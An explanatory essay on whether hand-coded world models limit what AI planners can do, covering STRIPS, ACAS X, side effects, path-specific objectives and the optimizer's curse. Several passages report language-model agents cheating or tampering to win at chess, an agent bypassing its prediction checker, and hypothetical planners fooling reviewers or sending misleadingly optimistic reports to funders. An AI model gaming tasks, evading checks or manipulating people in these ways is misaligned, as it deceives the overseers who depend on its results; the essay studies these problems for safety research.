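# Hand-coded world models as a constraint on what AI agents can plan

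## What does it mean to plan in a hand-coded world model?

An AI agent plans by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing among them. The part that makes these predictions is its world model. In a hand-coded world model, people decide which objects the model contains, what properties those objects have, and what each action does to them. In many recent systems, a neural network instead learns regularities from data and stores them as numbers that nobody can read. The difference interests AI safety researchers because a planner can only choose among futures that its world model can represent. By fixing what the model contains, people may rule out dangerous strategies, or they may mainly produce an agent that fails whenever the world contains something they left out.

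The idea of a world model goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions in them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) retells this history and reports that AI researchers still have no consensus on what the term means. For planning, a narrow definition is enough. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, defines a world model as a predictor of the next observation or state given a candidate action. It adds that a world model is not a controller, so something else has to search through the predictions and choose an action.

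### A robot that moves boxes

A warehouse robot might have a world model with three rooms in a row: the Dock, the Hall and the Store. Door D1 joins the Dock to the Hall, and door D2 joins the Hall to the Store. The model also contains one box and nothing else.

A *state*, s, describes the situation as fully as the model allows. Here a state consists of two facts, the room the robot is in and the room the box is in, so there are nine possible states. An *action*, a, is something the robot can do. The *transition model* T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the robot takes action a in state s. A *goal* specifies the states the robot should reach. Some agents instead have a *reward*, a number for each step that measures how well things are going. The *planner* is the procedure that searches for actions whose predicted outcome meets the goal or earns the most reward.

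A classic way to write such a model comes from STRIPS, a planning program that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed for robot problems and used with their robot Shakey. The warehouse robot needs two actions, adapted from a pair that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, used to explain the program:

```
Go(d, r1, r2)          drive through door d from room r1 to room r2
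  Preconditions:       In(Robot, r1), Connects(d, r1, r2)
  Delete:              In(Robot, r1)
  Add:                 In(Robot, r2)

Push(b, d, r1, r2)     push box b through door d from room r1 to room r2
  Preconditions:       In(b, r1), In(Robot, r1), Connects(d, r1, r2)
  Delete:              In(Robot, r1), In(b, r1)
  Add:                 In(Robot, r2), In(b, r2)
```

The lowercase letters are variables that the planner fills in. An action is available only in a state where its preconditions hold. It removes the facts on its delete list from the description of the state and adds those on its add list.

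Suppose the robot starts in the Hall, the box is in the Dock, and the goal is In(Box, Store). The goal is not yet true, so the planner looks for an action that would add it, and finds Push through D2. That requires both the box and the robot to be in the Hall. The box is not there, but a Push through D1 would bring it, provided the robot is in the Dock. Go through D1 puts the robot in the Dock, and its preconditions hold already. Run forwards, the chain is a three-step plan:

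| Moment | Robot | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hall | Dock |
| After Go(D1, Hall, Dock) | Dock | Dock |
| After Push(Box, D1, Dock, Hall) | Hall | Hall |
| After Push(Box, D2, Hall, Store) | Store | Store |

In this version nothing is uncertain: T is 1 for the state in the next row and 0 for the other eight.

An earlier logic-based planner needed explicit axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as a statement that objects stay put when the robot drives off. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) dropped these axioms. Its operators list only the relations that change, and the program assumes that all others still hold. This convention matters a good deal for safety because the planner assumes that any effect missing from the lists won't happen. If Push has no entry for the door frame, the planner assumes that pushing leaves the frame unharmed. The logic also doesn't guarantee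 that an operator, which changes a description during planning, matches the routine that drives the motors, and Nilsson and Fikes warned readers not to confuse the two.

Hand-written rules do not always amount to a world model. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections using rules that went straight from findings about the patient to a recommended treatment. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) uses MYCIN as its main example and argues that a program must be able to work out the effects of its own actions in order to plan. MYCIN could not predict the course of a patient's illness or what would happen if the patient took penicillin. The doctors who supplied its rules had already worked out the effects of the treatments.

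### Who wrote the model, and who can read it

People wrote every part of the warehouse model above. Engineers still build models by hand where they know or control the operating environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives aircraft controllers as an example.

In a common variant, people write the model's structure and the numbers are learned from data. Suppose the engineers log 1,000 pushes through each door, of which 950 succeed at D1 and 900 at D2, and a failed push leaves everything where it was. The rooms, doors and two actions stay the same, but T now assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 to the successful pushes. If driving never fails, the three-step plan works at the first attempt with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Zhang and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which roboticists rebuild a real scene inside a physics simulator,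 replay recorded movements in it, and adjust quantities such as mass and friction until the simulation matches the recording.

A model can also be *written by a machine and readable*, as when a language model writes the transition rules as an ordinary computer program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, stresses that the language model writes the code and the code then makes the predictions, the same way each time. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system whose program takes a set of typed objects and an action and returns the next set of objects. When the program's output doesn't match a recorded transition, the system uses the mismatch as a counterexample for the next draft.

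The remaining kind is the *learned black box*. The system in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) plans with a network that compresses observations into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. Unlike a conventional motion planner, it doesn't check each movement for collisions, because the network represents obstacles only implicitly, by predicting no motion into them. In the warehouse, such a model might never predict that the robot passes through a wall, but an engineer couldn't find a separate entry for the wall in it. Many current robots don't plan even in this sense. They use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without an intermediate prediction that anyone could write or read.

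These categories are not sharply separated. Zhang and colleagues also describe models whose facts look just like In(Box, Hall), but a neural network decides from the camera image whether each fact is true, and a person reading the fact can't see how the network decided.

People can write a system's rules by hand and still end up unable to understand them. TCAS II, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, runs on logic that engineers wrote by hand over decades. By 2010 it contained rules whose justification nobody could recover, according to Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, and a repair to one part had had unforeseen effects on others. An engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration told Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, that only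 "a small set of people" really understood it. These rules determine what to advise and are not a world model, but hand-written rules of any sort can become too complicated for people to follow. XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, had 6,200 rules when Soloway and colleagues (1987) examined it in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. About half of them changed every year, and changing them was getting harder.

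Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed to move the human effort from the rules to a model. People would describe sensor error, pilot response and aircraft motion, with numbers from operational data, and a computer would work out the best advice. The computation rests on one equation, given here in its reward form:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value V of a state is the reward R for the best available action plus the average value of the states that may follow, discounted by γ, a number at or just below 1. A planner starts with guessed values and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, applies the approach with costs in place of rewards. It describes each encounter with five state variables and, every second, looks up the precomputed cost of each possible piece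 of advice. In one case that Rosenkrans reports, the cost was 0.8 for staying silent and 0.1 for telling the pilot to level off, so the system advised leveling off.

People can inspect and argue about such a model, but Kochenderfer and colleagues conceded that an engineer might not be able to understand the logic in the resulting table directly. So a legible world model lets people see what a planner's predictions rest on, but they still have to run the planner to find out what it will do.

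A world model written by a language model can be readable and still have the wrong physics. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to predict the motion of a two-jointed robot arm. The programs ran and often fitted the data one step at a time. But with each of three language models, every baseline method produced programs that treated the fingertip as a point moving freely in the plane, although its motion depends on the joints.

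For success at the task, a world model's accuracy matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that looked three steps ahead in a machine-written program scored 7.5 in a simulated task, the same as when it planned in the true environment. The scores had to match because the program reproduced the environment bit for bit. A simple reactive rule with no model scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8, while planning with a language model's own guesses about the next state scored 0.0. That last result suggests that a bad model can be worse than none, although cost limited that planner to two steps and the experiment treated any unparseable reply as "nothing happens".

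### Planning inside the model, or checking against it

So far the robot has planned inside its model, but the same model can also be used only to check plans made elsewhere. Suppose a neural network trained on years of warehouse video proposes the plans. The engineers add a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In this case, no plan may end with a box in the Hall, because the Hall is the fire exit. A checker steps through each proposed plan using the add and delete lists. The three-step plan passes because the box leaves the Hall again, but a plan that stops after the second step fails because the box is still there.

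Dalrymple and colleagues base their proposal on this second use, and rank possible world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide. Their checker, which they call a verifier, would have to produce a proof of safety, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, but the system that proposes the actions could remain opaque.

When the robot plans inside the model, the search only constructs plans about rooms, doors and boxes. When the model only checks plans, the network that proposes them may have learned about much else. It could propose sending a box to the Store to block a guard's way out, and the checker would pass the plan as an ordinary delivery. Both uses also depend on every motor command having to go through the model. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays puzzle games using a component that checks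 its predictions. The component compares every predicted frame with the real one and halts the plan at the first mismatch, but the agent could bypass it because it also had direct access to the game.

### No such thing as a person

McCarthy defined a program's ontology as "the set of entities that its variables range over". MYCIN's included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died long before. He called such programs *brittle*, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually do not recognise their own limits.

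The warehouse robot's ontology consists of three rooms, two doors, a box and the robot itself. It has no concept of a person. Suppose a packer works just inside the Store every morning, in the way of the door. Of the 1,000 logged pushes through D2, 500 took place in the morning, and 400 of those succeeded, as did all 500 in the afternoon. The model has a single success probability for that door, estimated from the log as 0.90. The true probability is 0.80 before noon and 1.00 after, so 0.90 is wrong all day, and no other single number would be right all day. This is *misspecification*, which means that no setting of the model's free parts matches the real world, so more data does not fix it.

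The engineers could fix it by adding a variable for the time of day. Every prediction about the box would then be right on average, but the model would still have no state in which a person gets hurt. Even a model that is accurate about everything it represents can leave out what matters most.

Such a robot can have both the limited strategies that optimists tend to expect and the brittle failures that sceptics tend to expect. Optimists expect that an agent that can only search over rooms, doors and boxes will not find a plan that works by deceiving or coercing people. Sceptics expect that it will do harm, or simply stop working, whenever something outside its model matters. Because the robot's model does not include people, it cannot plot to get the packer out of its way, but it can also push the box into her legs.

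## Does leaving something out of the model stop an agent from using it?

The optimists' argument fits in a few lines. Split the facts about the warehouse at any moment into m, the facts that the robot's model can represent, and o, the facts that it omits. The packer's position belongs to o. To score a plan p, the planner computes

score(p) = Σ P(m₁, …, mₙ | p) × G(m₁, …, mₙ)

The sum runs over every sequence of model states that the plan might produce. P is the probability that the model assigns to a sequence, and G measures how well the sequence meets the goal. The omitted facts don't appear on the right-hand side, so two plans that lead to the same predictions about rooms and boxes receive the same score, even if one of them knocks the packer over. The planner can therefore prefer one plan to another only because of a predicted difference in rooms and boxes, not because of what the plan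 does to her.

Leaving the packer out of the model stops the robot from using her deliberately. To move her on purpose, the robot would have to predict that some action moves her and that the box goes through more easily once she has gone. Its model can't represent either prediction. Better search doesn't change this, because a planner with a million times the computing power would still search only through rooms and boxes, just further ahead.

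The argument doesn't rule out accidents, such as the box hitting the packer's legs.

### How an omitted effect can get back in

The argument has a gap when the model's numbers come from data. Suppose the engineers add a fast version of Push and log 1,000 fast pushes through door D2. Of these, 98% succeed, compared with 90% of ordinary pushes, because the packer hears the robot coming and jumps clear. Using a fast push at D2 raises the three-step plan's success probability from 0.855 to 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the planner picks it. Nothing in the model refers to a person, but the plan relies on frightening the packer, because the packer's reaction is reflected in the measured probability that the box gets through the door.

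The robot can use this trick only because somebody logged it first, and its planner can't improve on it by working out that a siren would frighten her more. But it will use the trick every morning and combine it with any others in the log. The argument holds in a slightly weaker form, which is that a planner cannot reason its way to an effect missing from its model but can exploit one that trial and error has already found. Engineers could prevent this by setting the probabilities themselves, from the width of the door and the power of the motors.

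### What chess engines and language models do when they are losing

A chess engine is a clear example of a planner with a narrow model. Its states are board positions, its actions are legal moves, and its goal is checkmate. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, plays far better than any human, but it never plans to tamper with the game, because no sequence of legal moves includes tampering.

Language-model agents have no such limit. In early 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research told seven language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish, which none of them could beat by playing well. TIME reported that the group ran hundreds of trials with each model and gave the models a text box for their reasoning, which the researchers could read. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude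 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers gave them hints, and o1 and o3-mini did not try. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

The percentages are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers change their models without notice, so the same test might give different results later. Palisade also left out preliminary runs in which o1-preview cheated more often.

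Newer models still cheat at chess, but how often depends heavily on the wording of the task. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2026 chess test with twenty games per condition. The test counted help from another chess engine as cheating, which is a milder offence than altering the game. When the instructions said that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed that one sentence to say that the test measured chess ability with other players, the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Phan and colleagues think the original wording set an impossible task and left the agents unsure what people expected of them.

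One benchmark includes chess and Go games that start from a favourable position. In these games, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and Grok 4.7 always did. Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of its chess games when the task included the words "Don't cheat!" Whether a language model cheats therefore depends on the model and the phrasing, so people have to test for it afresh each time, which they don't need to do with Stockfish.

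There is also some evidence that an agent's awareness of an option affects whether it takes it. On a matched set of non-chess tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted chances to cheat than newer agents did, and cheated less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, though, because the older models also cheated less often after they had found a clue.

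The contrast with Stockfish is limited evidence because the engine and the language models differ in two ways. Stockfish can represent only chess and can only choose moves, while the language models had a computer to work with. Either restriction prevents tampering by itself. Stockfish connected to a full computer still wouldn't tamper, because its search includes no computer commands. A language model that could output only legal moves couldn't tamper either, but it could still pick moves that it expects to rattle a particular opponent. A narrow world model would prevent that strategy too.

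### Can an AI learn about solar cells without learning about people?

Chess is also an unusually favorable case for the argument because the whole goal, checkmate, is a fact about the board, so people can state it in the model's own terms. Johannes C. Mayer and Steven Byrnes, two alignment researchers, have argued over whether anything similar could work for an AI with a job in the outside world.

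Mayer wants to understand intelligence well enough to write ordinary code that builds world models. He suggests that someone who knew how the program stored its concepts could then write an algorithm to find the minimum set of concepts a task needs. For many tasks, that set would exclude human psychology. An AI limited to those concepts couldn't think about manipulating people, even if a learned part of its world model contained the relevant knowledge. He concedes that the method wouldn't be perfect.

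Byrnes replies that influencing people is useful for most hard goals. For an AI trying to develop a better solar cell, the best plan will include getting people to provide more resources for experiments. He also doubts that a learning system could stay ignorant of people. An algorithm that can learn about cars by looking at a street will also learn about humans, and one that can figure out an engine can figure out human psychology. He sees problems with each of the obvious workarounds. Developers could remove people from the training data, which would cause problems of its own. They could look for the concept of a person inside the finished model, but they would have to be able to understand the model. Or they could write people in by hand as a separate module, but the rest of the model would still have to learn from unlabelled data and could learn about people from it.

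The solar cell argument depends on the word "best". If the task is to run the most successful solar research programme possible, the planner needs concepts from psychology, and Mayer's algorithm would keep them. If the task is to find a more efficient material using a physics simulator and a fixed budget, the planner can work with only light, electrons and crystal structure. It would probably do worse than a planner that could also lobby for a bigger laboratory. Byrnes has shown that the restriction makes a planner less effective, possibly much less, but people can choose to accept that by setting a narrower task.

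His objection about cars and humans applies only to some systems. However many pushes the warehouse robot logged, it would adjust its probabilities without ever forming the idea of a person, because its hand-coded structure has no place for one. Similarly, a program that learns only from chess positions won't discover cars. But Mayer wants his program to build a model of a large world by learning from data, so the objection applies to it fully. The constraint would then depend entirely on the filter, which would have to recognise psychology in whatever form the program had stored it.

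Even a filter that perfectly removed every concept to do with minds could leave an agent able to manipulate people. Suppose the model keeps a variable for the laboratory's budget, since experiments cost money, and an action called "send progress report". If, in the data, the budget rises after optimistic reports, the planner will send optimistic reports whether or not the results justify them. It would then be manipulating its funders, even though its model has no concept of a funder. Many of the quantities that matter to a real task, such as prices, deadlines and approvals, result from people's decisions, so deleting psychology from the model restricts the planner less than it appears to.

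Mayer also suggests limiting how many steps ahead the AI can search. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and that it may take fewer than the intended plan. Chess supports his point, because tampering, when it is possible, is a much shorter way to win than outplaying Stockfish.

### Designing AI without models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that safety researchers should put more effort into designs that keep human psychology out of an AI. Most practical safety proposals instead had an AI learn what people want from their choices, statements or approval.

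Their main argument is about checking the AI's work. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city. If the AI has information about trains and streets but not about what impresses engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found designs that look better than they are.

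Suppose half of 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 45 good designs and 5 bad ones, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the AI knows its reviewers well enough to make its bad designs equally convincing. The reviewers then approve 45 good designs and 45 bad ones, so an approved design is no more likely to be good than one they haven't reviewed. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which means a high mark is no longer good evidence of knowledge.

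Leaving people out of the model doesn't remove the problem entirely. When reviewers catch a flawed design, they will send the system back for repairs, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts once per round of repairs, not throughout the AI's search.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. An AI that knows nothing about people and pursues the wrong objective by mistake might fill the world with solved puzzles, but one that knows exactly what people value could do something much worse if a sign error reversed its objective. OpenAI had a small accident of this type while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward overnight, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had instructions to mark very low. Kumar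 and Garrabrant see a similar risk of manipulation, because they think a system with an accurate model of people is only a small error away from using that model against them. More speculatively, they add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that predicting people might produce parts of the system that pursue their own goals, though they consider the added risk of the latter small.

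Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several drawbacks to leaving people out of the model. People would have to turn what they want into a precise task that makes no reference to people, and formal task descriptions usually leave out something that matters. It is also unclear how an AI that only proves theorems or arranges atoms would lead to a better future, since somebody still has to decide what to do with the results. Human thinking may be the best guide to some kinds of work, in which case developers who use it will outcompete those who don't. Information about people gets in anyway, since even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. People also can't closely supervise how the AI thinks, because correcting its reasoning would teach it about them.

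The transit example runs into this problem immediately, because a transit system is for people. Still, an AI could represent passengers as numbers per hour between stops, which would be enough to plan routes without modelling what makes a reviewer approve a plan. "Human model" covers quite different things, and a designer can include some and leave out others. The warehouse robot's model needs to include where the packer is standing so that the robot can avoid her, but it doesn't need to include her beliefs.

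But a robot that knows where she is standing can also plan to move her. Once the model includes her position, we can no longer rule out a deliberate shove by pointing to what the model omits.

### Keeping the person in the model but cutting a path

A designer can use a *causal influence diagram* to keep the packer in the model without giving the robot a reason to move her. Arrows in the diagram show what affects what among an agent's action, the state of the world and the reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use such a diagram to identify which variables an agent could have an incentive to control. For a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from its action, through that variable, to its reward.

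Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a method. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers then let the agent choose its actions in a model where its influence on the delicate part has gone:

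```
The real situation:           A ───► S ───► R
                              │             ▲
                              └────► Z ─────┘

The model used for choosing:  A ───► S ───► R

▲
                                     Z ─────┘
```

A is the action, S the ordinary part of the state, Z the delicate part and R the reward. In the lower diagram Z still affects the reward, so the agent has to take it into account, but no arrow runs from the action to Z. To fill in Z, the designers pick a harmless default action, such as waiting, and ask what Z would have been if the agent had taken it. An action a then has the value

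value(a) = expected total reward if the agent does a, with Z as it would have been under the default

This is a *path-specific objective*, since it counts only the reward that reaches the agent along the paths the designers have left in place.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a slow route or a faster one, but a person is standing on the faster route, beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

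| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective values each plan as though the person will stay put. Barging and then taking the short way is therefore worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, though, the agent notices and takes the short way, which an agent with no representation of the person couldn't do.

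Farquhar and colleagues also tried a clumsy version of the agent, which makes a random move a tenth of the time. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes advantage of the open path. Cutting the arrow removes the agent's reason to barge without giving it a reason to be careful.

In the warehouse, the engineers would add the packer's position as a variable and have the planner assume that she stays where she would be if the robot waited. If the fast push helps only by making her jump, it loses its advantage in the score. This fixes the problem that the logged data created, but the engineers have to know about the packer to do it.

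Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adapting an earlier simulation of a recommendation system, in which neural networks choose topics for users, who grow more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This favours networks whose users have developed predictable tastes, although nobody asked for that. The researchers treated tastes as delicate and changed the score used for copying. One version of the new score rated each network as though its users still had their initial tastes. Over 100 runs, tastes still drifted, but less than under the original score, and recommendations stayed about as accurate.

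Users' tastes still drifted, however. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same things. So removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in exactly the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no good way to prove that something is stable, though one bad example is enough to show that it isn't.

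The method is also hard to apply. The designers who draw the diagram have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question, and find a way to observe it, which is difficult for something like a belief. For effects that unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't supply the missing numbers, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Most importantly, they need a variable for the thing they want to protect. They can add one to a hand-coded model, but in a learned model of the kind Byrnes has in mind, they would first have to find everywhere the model represents people, and an arrow they missed would leave the incentive in place.

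## What happens to whatever the model omits or gets wrong?

A robot with no reason to hurt the packer can still hurt her through a *side effect*, which is a change that an agent causes in something its goal or model does not mention. It can also hurt her because a planner that compares many plans tends to pick one that its model rates too highly. More thorough search can make both problems worse.

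### Trading away what nobody mentioned

Side effects are systematically harmful, rather than a random mix of good and bad, when the thing left out competes with the goal for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this competition leads to disaster.

In this setting, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and a person's utility U rises with every one of them. Limited resources restrict the possible states to those where C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once it reaches 0, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving that objective as far as the constraint allows.

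Suppose the warehouse engineers care about delivery speed, x, and the packer's safety, y. Zero is an ordinary level of each, and negative numbers are worse. Both take up the robot's time, so x + y can't exceed 4. Total value is

V = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

Each extra unit of speed or safety adds half as much value as the unit before. The robot starts out slow and safe, and its objective includes only speed.

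| Speed x | Safety y | Total value V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

Speed improves in every row, but total value rises at first and then collapses, so engineers who judged the robot by its early results would be pleased with it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with any incomplete objective if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall low enough. The robot then eventually drives utility down to u or below, however low u is. Diminishing returns like those in the example satisfy the compactness condition if utility and resource use are each a sum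 of separate terms, one per attribute, and every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

Both conditions matter. If V were x + y, each gain in speed would equal the loss in safety, and total value would stay at 4 however fast the robot went. If the engineers fitted padding that kept safety from falling below 1, the robot would stop at a speed of 3 with a total value of 1.38, higher than when it started.

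The theorem concerns incomplete objectives, and an incomplete world model guarantees one, because a goal written in the model's terms can't mention anything the model lacks. But a narrow model also limits how far the robot can exploit what its objective leaves out. The theorem assumes that the robot eventually does as well on its objective as the world permits, and a planner with a narrow model often won't. If the warehouse robot can set its own speed, it will raise it as far as its motors allow, which leaves the packer worse off. But if its model has no guard rail, it will never work out that removing the rail would save even more time.

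Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain, but they concede that this is hard when those attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, people could revise the objective at regular intervals. At the start of the example, a little more speed is worth 16 times as much as the same amount of safety, so the engineers can let the robot speed up. At x = 2 the two are worth the same, and the engineers should stop it there. Regular revision works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check, and lowers safety only when that increases speed. If the robot might destroy safety for almost no gain, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

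### What feedback can teach a robot with no word for "rug"

Research on planning treats side effects as a normal result of using models. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of a complex real setting is incomplete, whether hand-coded or learned. They give the example of a driverless car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules but drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. This is the best plan under a model that includes travel time but not splashing.

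One remedy is to have the agent learn from people's objections. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a simulated robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way. The robot collects feedback about which actions people dislike, trains a second model to predict the penalty for actions it hasn't tried, and plans again. Its original task keeps priority, but people set a *slack*, which is how much worse the robot may do at the task to avoid side effects.

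The method finds the minimum slack by solving the planning problem twice, once normally and once with every offending action disabled. If the quickest route crosses the rug and takes 10 steps, and the quickest clean route takes 14, the robot needs a slack of 4 to keep the rug clean. If no clean route exists, no amount of slack is enough, and people have to decide how much dirt they will accept.

The type of feedback made a large difference in the simulations. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and names a better action, greatly reduced the damage with few examples. Asking a person to approve or reject randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced it, after 500 questions. Demonstrations of the whole task did not always help, even when the robot received more of them, because they taught it nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

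All of this depends on the robot's model having a variable for the type of surface under the box, which lets the robot generalise from one patch of rug to the rest. The warehouse robot has no variable for the packer or the time of day, so it could only associate her complaints with something it does represent, such as pushing through door D2. It would then treat that push as equally bad in the afternoon, when she isn't there. Since D2 is the only way into the Store, it would have to accept the penalty or stop delivering.

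Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore also tested *environment shaping*, in which people change the robot's surroundings instead of its model. The robot shares samples of its planned routes, and a person who can see the problem rearranges things so that the routes do less harm. In the warehouse, someone could move the packer's bench away from the door. Amazon similarly changed the layout of its warehouses and covered skylights to reduce glare, which helped its robots work better. The method is useful only where people control the environment, which rules out most public streets.

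Other remedies penalise the robot for changing things unnecessarily, or make it ask permission before altering anything whose importance is uncertain. These too can protect only what the model represents. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe a planning problem in which a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner can find a route that leaves the animals room to move, but only because the people who wrote the model included oil and its effects.

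Klassen and colleagues think hand-written models have an advantage here, because people who write a model and a goal together have to think about the part of the world they are modeling, and they know which facts the goal can refer to. Someone who writes a goal for a learned model may not know what the model contains. But a large learned model might represent a vase that someone writing a small model by hand never thought of, so a planner could avoid breaking it. The planner can also offer a person several different plans to choose from, so that the person can catch side effects the model can't represent. This takes a lot of human attention, and the person has to notice the problem.

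### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

Besides omitting something important, a model can be wrong about what it includes, and planning makes such errors worse than they look.

Suppose the robot compares several plans that are in fact equally good, and its model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors tend to cancel out across all the plans, but the robot picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, the estimate for that plan is too high by 1.54 with 10 plans, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000.

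*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. In this example the robot loses nothing by its choice, since all the plans are equally good, but people who rely on the estimate can be misled. Suppose every plan has a true value of 0 and the engineers accept only plans that score at least 2. None should pass, but if the robot considers 10 plans, there is a 21% chance that at least one will. If it considers 1,000, at least one almost certainly will.

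The effect is weaker when some plans really are much better than others. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007, but this pattern remained. The effect is also weaker when plans share the same errors. If every plan uses door D2, an error about D2 raises or lowers all their scores together and doesn't change which plan ranks highest.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to distrust high estimates in proportion to how unreliable they are. If the true values of plans are normally distributed around an average m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, the standard Bayesian adjustment is

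adjusted value = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If plan values average m = 5 with a standard deviation of τ = 2, a familiar plan with an estimate of 8 and an error of σ = 1 gets an adjusted value of 7.4. An unfamiliar plan with an estimate of 10 and an error of σ = 3 gets only 6.5, so the robot should choose the familiar one. But someone has to supply σ, and a hand-written model doesn't normally include an estimate of its own error. If the programmers forgot the packer when they wrote the model, they probably also forgot to allow for her in σ.

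### Exploiting bugs in simulated physics

Software errors often don't follow a bell curve. A bug may give most plans the right score and a few an absurdly high one. If one plan in every 1,000 triggers such a bug, a search through 10 random plans will find a bugged plan about 1% of the time. A search through 1,000 will find one 63% of the time, and a search through 10,000 almost always will. The planner will then choose the bugged plan over every correctly scored plan.

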